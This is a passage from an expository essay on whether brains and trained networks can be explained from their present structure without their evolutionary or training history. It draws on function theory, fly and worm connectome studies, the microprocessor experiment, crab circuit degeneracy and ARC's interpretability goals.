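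The small genome seems to have kept general patterns rather than task-specific tricks, though not in every case. When a new network learned to read house numbers, starting it from a genome network trained on photographs helped as much as copying all the original weights, with 92 times fewer parameters. Copying only the first two layers through the genome worked better than copying their weights directly. But copying only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights, presumably because those layers were specialised for the original photographs. A genome trained on handwritten digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10, compressed networks started with a higher score but learned no faster after that.

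These experiments show that specifying a network can take far less information than listing its weights. They are weaker evidence about brains, partly because the cortex would need compression of at least 100,000 times, well beyond anything in these tests. Shuvaev and colleagues also updated the genome from weights that the large network had learned, whereas animals do not write what they learn into their genes. They acknowledge that this step is biologically unrealistic and say they did not intend a detailed model of evolution or development.

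### The computation a short record needs

A vast search can therefore leave a short record, but using that record may still take a lot of computation. The human genome fits into 750 megabytes, but producing an adult brain also requires growth and a world to learn from. Cotra estimates that a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP between birth and age 32, ten times as much as AlphaStar's training. This excludes the work of growing the brain before birth. The genome network also has to run once for every connection in the large network, which is more than 600,000 times for the handwritten digits.

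Finding a short record can take much more computation than using it. If evolution took 10^41 FLOP to produce at most 6 billion bits, it used at least 10^31 FLOP per bit, or about ten million human lifetimes of brain activity. Much of this was probably unnecessary, so a better search could need less. But even gradient descent needed extra computation to find a compact solution. Shuvaev and colleagues repeated their procedure 500 times on the handwritten digits, using a sixth of the training data each time, which amounts to about 83 passes through the data. An ordinary network reached its full accuracy in about 20. As with the list of hashes that illustrated logical depth, the number of bits in the result gives little idea of how much computation was needed to find it.

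Cotra considered whether AI researchers could take a shortcut by designing a model that performs as much computation as a brain but has only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the genome. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per time step, compared with 1 to 100 in a typical network. She doubted that researchers could do this quickly. They would have to learn how the genome directs the growth of a brain, or find an equally efficient scheme without that knowledge. They would also need a way to search through the parameter values, and she saw little evidence that gradient descent would work in such a space.

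## Whether a brain can be explained without its evolutionary history

Nobody recorded the search that produced brains, and soft tissue rarely fossilises, so neuroscientists have to work mostly from living animals. How much this limits them depends on what they want to explain. In 1961 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler near his summer home in New Hampshire had flown south on a particular night in August. The shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a cold front set it off. Mayr called these proximate causes. The ultimate causes were that a warbler eats insects and would starve there in winter, and that evolution had given its species genes for responding to such signals. A screech owl nesting next to it had no such genes and stayed. Mayr thought biologists could have avoided many quarrels by noticing that one side meant the proximate cause and the other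 the ultimate one.

Two years later Nikolaas Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, divided the subject into four questions. They carry over fairly well to trained networks.

| Question | For the warbler | For a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Which signals and brain circuits start the flight? | How do the parameters turn an input into an output? |
| Development | How did this bird grow or learn the response? | What happened in the inner loop? |
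| Evolution | Which ancestors had the response, and in what form? | What is the surviving lineage? |
| Survival value | How does leaving help warblers survive and breed? | Why does the feature raise the score? |

Evolution, the outer loop, shaped some of a brain's structure, and the brain's own growth and learning, the inner loop, shaped the rest. An unexplained feature of a brain is therefore not necessarily a result of evolution.

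Some biologists think Mayr separated proximate from ultimate causes too sharply. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland et al., 2011) argues that this division may now hamper research, because what animals do during their lives also changes what selection favours. Outer loops in machine learning have the same feedback, because researchers look at the results of one run before choosing the next.

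### Two accounts of function

"The function of the heart is to pump blood" can describe what the heart contributes to the body or explain why animals have hearts. Philosophers disagree about which of these makes pumping blood the heart's function.

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) treats a part's function as its contribution to something that a larger system can do. Scientists explain a complicated ability by showing how simpler abilities of the parts combine to produce it, which does not require knowing the system's history. The ability does not even have to be useful. Cummins says that if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, anatomists would still explain how their wings enable them to fly.

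He also denies that a function can explain why an organ exists. Many single-celled freshwater organisms have a contractile vacuole, a small pouch that pumps out excess water. Some marine species have one too, although their problem is too little water, and the vacuole almost certainly exists for the same reason in both. Mutation changes an organism's inherited plan whether or not the change is useful, and selection can only remove bad plans, not rewrite them.

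This argument is less convincing for a search with many steps, because the plans that mutation can reach depend on which earlier plans survived. In the Avida experiments, for example, programs hardly ever assembled the code for the hardest function unless selection had already preserved pieces of it for other uses. Selection is a large part of why those instructions ended up in one program, even though it did not create any of them.

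*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) argues that an organ's function depends on its history. Roughly, a heart is for pumping because earlier hearts' pumping helped spread the genes that build hearts. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) defends a similar theory, in which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The best argument for this view is that it explains how an organ can fail at its function. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, yet pumping is still its function, which is why doctors call it diseased. In Cummins's account, a thing functions as a pump only if it can pump, so the diseased heart seems to have lost its function instead of failing at it.

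A defender of Cummins can answer that a heart that fails to pump still occupies the place in the circulation where a typical heart pumps. This works for hearts because there are billions of healthy ones for comparison. It would be harder to apply to a one-off system, where nobody knows what is typical.

Millikan also accepts an odd consequence of her view. If molecules came together by accident and formed an exact double of you, the double's heart would have no function, because it has no history, and its eyes would not be for seeing. But its blood would circulate, and a physiologist could explain how in the same way as for anyone else. Millikan does not dispute this kind of explanation. She calls Cummins's notion "highly illuminating" and objects only to treating it as an account of purpose. She points out that, by his definition, clouds arguably have the function of making rain.

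The two accounts therefore conflict less than they seem to. An explanation of what a brain can do needs only functions in Cummins's sense. History matters for judging that a part is failing or explaining why it is there. Likewise, if chance produced an exact copy of a trained network, only the original could have a bug left over from its training.

Biologists also have a practical reason to start from the present. Amundson and Lauder (1994), in *Function Without Purpose*, show that anatomists mostly use functions in Cummins's sense, and argue that they have to. To establish a selected function, a biologist must show that ancestors with the structure reproduced more because of one particular effect, which is "virtually impossible" to do in retrospect for any given structure. Anatomists can measure what a muscle does today. They may even measure what it could do at lengths it never reaches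 in a living animal, since that also follows from its structure. Very few explanations of brains would be possible if they had to begin with what selection had favoured.

Some brain functions have no evolutionary history. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so evolution had little time to select a circuit for reading. In people who can read, some brain areas come to specialise in it through learning.

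### Explaining a fly from its wiring

The circuit behind the fruit fly's sense of direction is one of the best examples of a brain circuit that people understand from its structure. Decades before anyone saw it, theorists had worked out how neurons could keep track of which way an animal is facing. In their model, called a ring attractor, the neurons form a ring and each has its own preferred direction. Neurons with similar preferences excite one another, and those with different preferences inhibit one another, so one patch of the ring stays active while the rest is silent. The position of this "bump" represents the animal's heading. Two further groups of neurons, one for each direction of turning, push the bump around the ring as the animal turns.

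The fly has such a circuit. Its compass neurons connect in a doughnut-shaped part of the brain, and a bump of activity there follows the fly as it turns. The bump stays put when the fly stops, even in darkness. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) lists other signs that theory had predicted. For instance, when there are two competing landmarks, the bump settles on one and only occasionally switches to the other. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (a connectome is a map of the connections in a nervous system) maps the neurons at the core of the circuit. It concludes that the wiring, the activity and the responses to interference all strongly suggest a ring attractor.

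One feature did not fit. The fly's ring has far fewer separate units than theorists thought it needed. In a simple model of the ring, the strength of the connection between neurons j and k is

J_I + J_E cos(θ_j − θ_k)

where θ is a neuron's preferred direction, J_E sets how strongly the connection depends on direction, and J_I is an inhibition that applies to every pair. With very many neurons, the bump can rest anywhere. With a handful, it should slide towards a few favourite positions, like a marble on a bumpy track, and slow turns should fail to move it.

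Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, looked for these faults in flies walking on a ball in the dark and found no sign of them in several flies. They then showed mathematically that a ring of N neurons has N − 3 values of J_E at which the track becomes perfectly flat. For six neurons, the values are 12, 4 and 2.4. At these values, the same number of neurons is active wherever the bump sits, and the bump can rest at any angle. At a value in between, such as 3 or 6, the number of active neurons changes as the bump moves, and the bump drifts. However, a small ring tolerates noise and mistuning badly.

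None of this work required knowing the fly's evolutionary history. How a real fly reaches a suitable value and keeps it is a separate question about development and evolution. But theory helped a great deal, as it did with the learned optimisers, where Maheswaranathan and colleagues recognised momentum from textbooks. A researcher who didn't know about ring attractors might have studied the same wiring for years without understanding it.

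*The head direction circuit of two insect species* (Pisokas, Heinze and Webb, 2020) models the fly's circuit and a related locust circuit with different connections. Both work as ring attractors, but the fly's pattern of inhibition lets it respond faster to turns, and extra connections make the locust's circuit more tolerant of noise. The models explain what each difference in wiring does, but they can't establish that selection favoured speed in flies, a kind of claim that Amundson and Lauder say biologists can rarely demonstrate.

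### Testing a model of the whole fly brain

The ring is a small circuit whose job people already understood. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated far more of the fly's brain, 127,400 neurons at once. Their model is very crude. Each neuron adds up its inputs, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and then resets. The number of connections between two neurons determines how strongly one affects the other, and each neuron's predicted chemical messenger determines whether it excites or inhibits. The effect of a single connection was the only adjustable number in the model.

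Shiu and colleagues mainly tested feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the model, switching on the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 every time. When the connection strengths were randomly shuffled, MN9 was activated in only 1 of 100 simulations.

They then compared the model with real flies. In the largest test, they used light to switch on each of 106 types of neuron and watched whether the proboscis moved.

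| Test | Model | Real flies |
|---|---|---|
| Cell types predicted to lift the proboscis | 11 | 10 of them did |
| Cell types predicted not to | 95 | 4 of them did |
| Ten known feeding cell types: respond to sugar | 10 | 10 |
| The same ten: enough to trigger feeding | 8 | 10 |
| The same ten: needed for feeding | 3 | 5 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. That figure slightly overstates its performance, because only 14 of the types moved the proboscis and always answering "no" would have scored 87%. The model identified 10 of the 14 with one false alarm, which is still remarkable for a model with a single adjustable number.

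Some of the misses have plausible explanations. The cell type Phantom triggers feeding in flies but not in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so it probably triggers feeding by stopping that neuron from suppressing others. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there is no suppression to stop. Another type, Usnea, has a strong effect in real flies and none in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it signals through neuropeptides, small proteins that the wiring diagram does not show. They disabled a gene in Usnea alone that cells need to process neuropeptides, and the effect resembled that of silencing the neuron.

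A simulation with over 100,000 neurons explains little by itself, since it is about as complicated as the brain it simulates. But it let Shiu and colleagues stimulate and silence hundreds of neurons in turn, which would be slow in flies. They found 47 neurons that respond to sugar and can activate MN9, a circuit small enough for people to study. Fourteen of these are also necessary for a normal response in the model.

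In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modeled the fly's visual system using the measured connections of 64 cell types. They didn't know the properties of individual neurons or the strengths of their connections, so they found values for these by training the model with gradient descent to detect motion. The model's predictions of how each type of neuron responds agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

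This method does require an assumption about what the circuit is for, which in Millikan's sense would be a claim about evolution. In practice it was enough to know that flies detect motion, which anyone can confirm by testing a fly. The task supplied information that the wiring lacked, and nobody had to find out how the ability evolved.

### A worm, a mouse and a microprocessor

People who doubt that a wiring diagram can explain a brain usually cite the roundworm *C. elegans*. John White and colleagues published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, and researchers still can't predict everything it does. They have explained some of its behaviour. For example, by 1985 biologists had used a laser to kill candidate neurons and trace the circuit that makes the worm back away when touched on the head. But a list of connections doesn't include how strong they are or, in many cases, whether they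 excite or inhibit.

In 2023 a group at Princeton switched on worm neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The responses often differed from those expected from the anatomy, partly because neurons release chemicals that reach cells they aren't directly connected to. So a good deal of the difficulty in explaining the worm's brain comes from missing measurements of the finished animal, as with the Usnea neuron in the fly, and its evolutionary history would not supply them.

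Measurements of larger brains are also improving. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections, and recordings of roughly 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. Researchers in the project also trained an artificial network that predicts how such neurons respond to new videos. Its predictions are good, but it is another trained network whose workings would need to be explained.

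In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested what neuroscientists could learn if they could measure everything. They applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers and games consoles. They knew all of its 3,510 transistors and every connection, and could record every signal without noise. The chip's "behaviours" were three games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders.

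In one test, the researchers removed transistors one at a time, the equivalent of studying brain damage. Some removals stopped one game from starting but left the other two working. Each transistor does a small part of some general operation, such as adding two numbers, that one game happens to need in circumstances where the others do not. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from such a result that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. Other methods were no more informative. They showed, for example, that the activity of some transistors tracked the brightness of the screen, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. The analyses found many patterns but did not reveal how the chip is organised.

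This weakens the argument that neuroscience has lacked only data. But the 6502 does have a short explanation, in terms of registers, an arithmetic unit and a cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions, and the methods failed to find it. Many years of failure to explain the brain are likewise compatible with the brain having a short explanation that these methods have missed.

Engineers designed the chip in separate parts so that other engineers could understand it, whereas brains evolved without that requirement. The experiment therefore can't show that brains have a similarly tidy description, but it is evidence that these methods can fail to find such a description even when one exists, so their failure on brains is a poor reason to conclude that there is none.

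### Many circuits with the same rhythm

Even a well-understood circuit can contain details that its mechanism does not explain. In crabs and lobsters, a group of about 30 neurons controls the stomach. Some of them produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three sets of neurons fire in turn, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. One set acts as a pacemaker and inhibits the other two while it fires. When it stops, the other two recover at different speeds, so one fires before the other.

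Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder asked in 2004 how precisely the circuit's parts have to be set for it to work. They simplified the circuit to three model neurons and seven connections, allowed five or six versions of each, and simulated all of the more than 20 million combinations. About 450,000 produced a rhythm within the range measured in real animals. Some of these had almost indistinguishable rhythms despite very different connection strengths and cell properties. Biologists use the term degeneracy for cases where different structures do the same job.

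By a rough count, it takes 24.3 bits to specify one of the 20 million combinations. Requiring a realistic rhythm removes about 5.5 bits, and the remaining 18.8 could be almost anything. (The real requirement is somewhat stricter, because Prinz and colleagues started with model neurons that already behaved plausibly.) The need for the rhythm therefore explains only a small part of why a particular crab has a strong connection in one place and a weak one in another.

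The rest may lie in the crab's own life more than in its evolution. Neurons continually replace the channels that carry current across their membranes, and they seem to adjust the number of each type to keep their activity near a target. This rule could lead two crabs to different settings that work equally well. Measurements in real crabs have found that the settings of the same type of neuron differ two- to fourfold between animals. The rule would explain why each crab's settings work together, but their exact values would still depend on each neuron's initial state and what happened to it afterward.

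These differences can matter when conditions change, so they shouldn't be dismissed as noise. Crab circuits with similar rhythms at ordinary temperatures can break down in quite different ways when researchers heat them. To predict how a given circuit will fail, researchers need to know its actual settings as well as the general mechanism. They don't need to know its history if they can measure those settings.

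### How good a precedent brains are

The brain can be treated as a warning because evolution, an outer loop, produced a learning system that people still can't fully explain. After more than a century of work, nobody can explain how the human brain holds a conversation, and researchers still argue about how the cortex changes its connections when an animal learns, including whether it does anything resembling backpropagation. An automated search over learning procedures might produce another such system. VeLO and DiscoRL's meta-network are already small examples of learned rules that nobody has reduced to a formula.

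The usual reply is that neuroscientists have had very poor access to their subject. They cannot record all 86 billion neurons of a human brain, copy the brain, or rerun the same moment with one connection removed. People who study artificial networks can do the equivalent with theirs. Progress on the fly also came quickly once its wiring was available, which suggests that access was a large part of the problem.

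Limited access can't have been the only obstacle. Jonas and Kording had perfect access to their chip, and ARC has perfect access to the tiny networks in AlgZoo but cannot yet explain them to its own standard.

The AlgZoo networks also weaken the precedent. They are hard to explain even though no long search over architectures or learning rules produced them, so an inner loop alone can make a network hard to explain. Both loops shape an adult human brain. It could be hard to explain because of evolution's enormous search, decades of learning, or its size, and nobody has separated the effects of the three.

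The circuits that researchers understand best include the fly's ring circuit, the worm's touch-response circuit and the crab's rhythm-generating circuit. Their layout comes mostly from inherited instructions, so it is largely a product of evolution, the outer loop. The mammalian cortex depends much more on learning and is far less well understood. If evolution's search were the main source of obscurity, one might expect the innate circuits to be harder to understand. This comparison is weak evidence, because the understood circuits are also tiny, and researchers chose them partly for being easy to study. A fair test would compare an innate circuit with a learned one of about the same size.

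Nobody has shown that any part of a brain lacks an efficient explanation, and further failures to find one would not show it. Much about the brain is still unexplained, and neuroscientists keep explaining more of it. Their successes do not prove that the rest can be explained, since people naturally explain the easy parts first. But the record does not support the stronger claim that evolution produced structure with no reason that anyone could state briefly.

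Brains are also a poor test of ARC's plan because the search that produced them began hundreds of millions of years before neuroscientists could observe it. The only remaining evidence of that search is fossils, traces in DNA, and living relatives from surviving lineages, such as the locust. An AI developer could store the settings, scores and seeds of every run, keep checkpoints as Lenski keeps frozen bacteria, and restart the search from any of them, but a developer who keeps only the final model will know less about its relatives than biologists know about the fly's.
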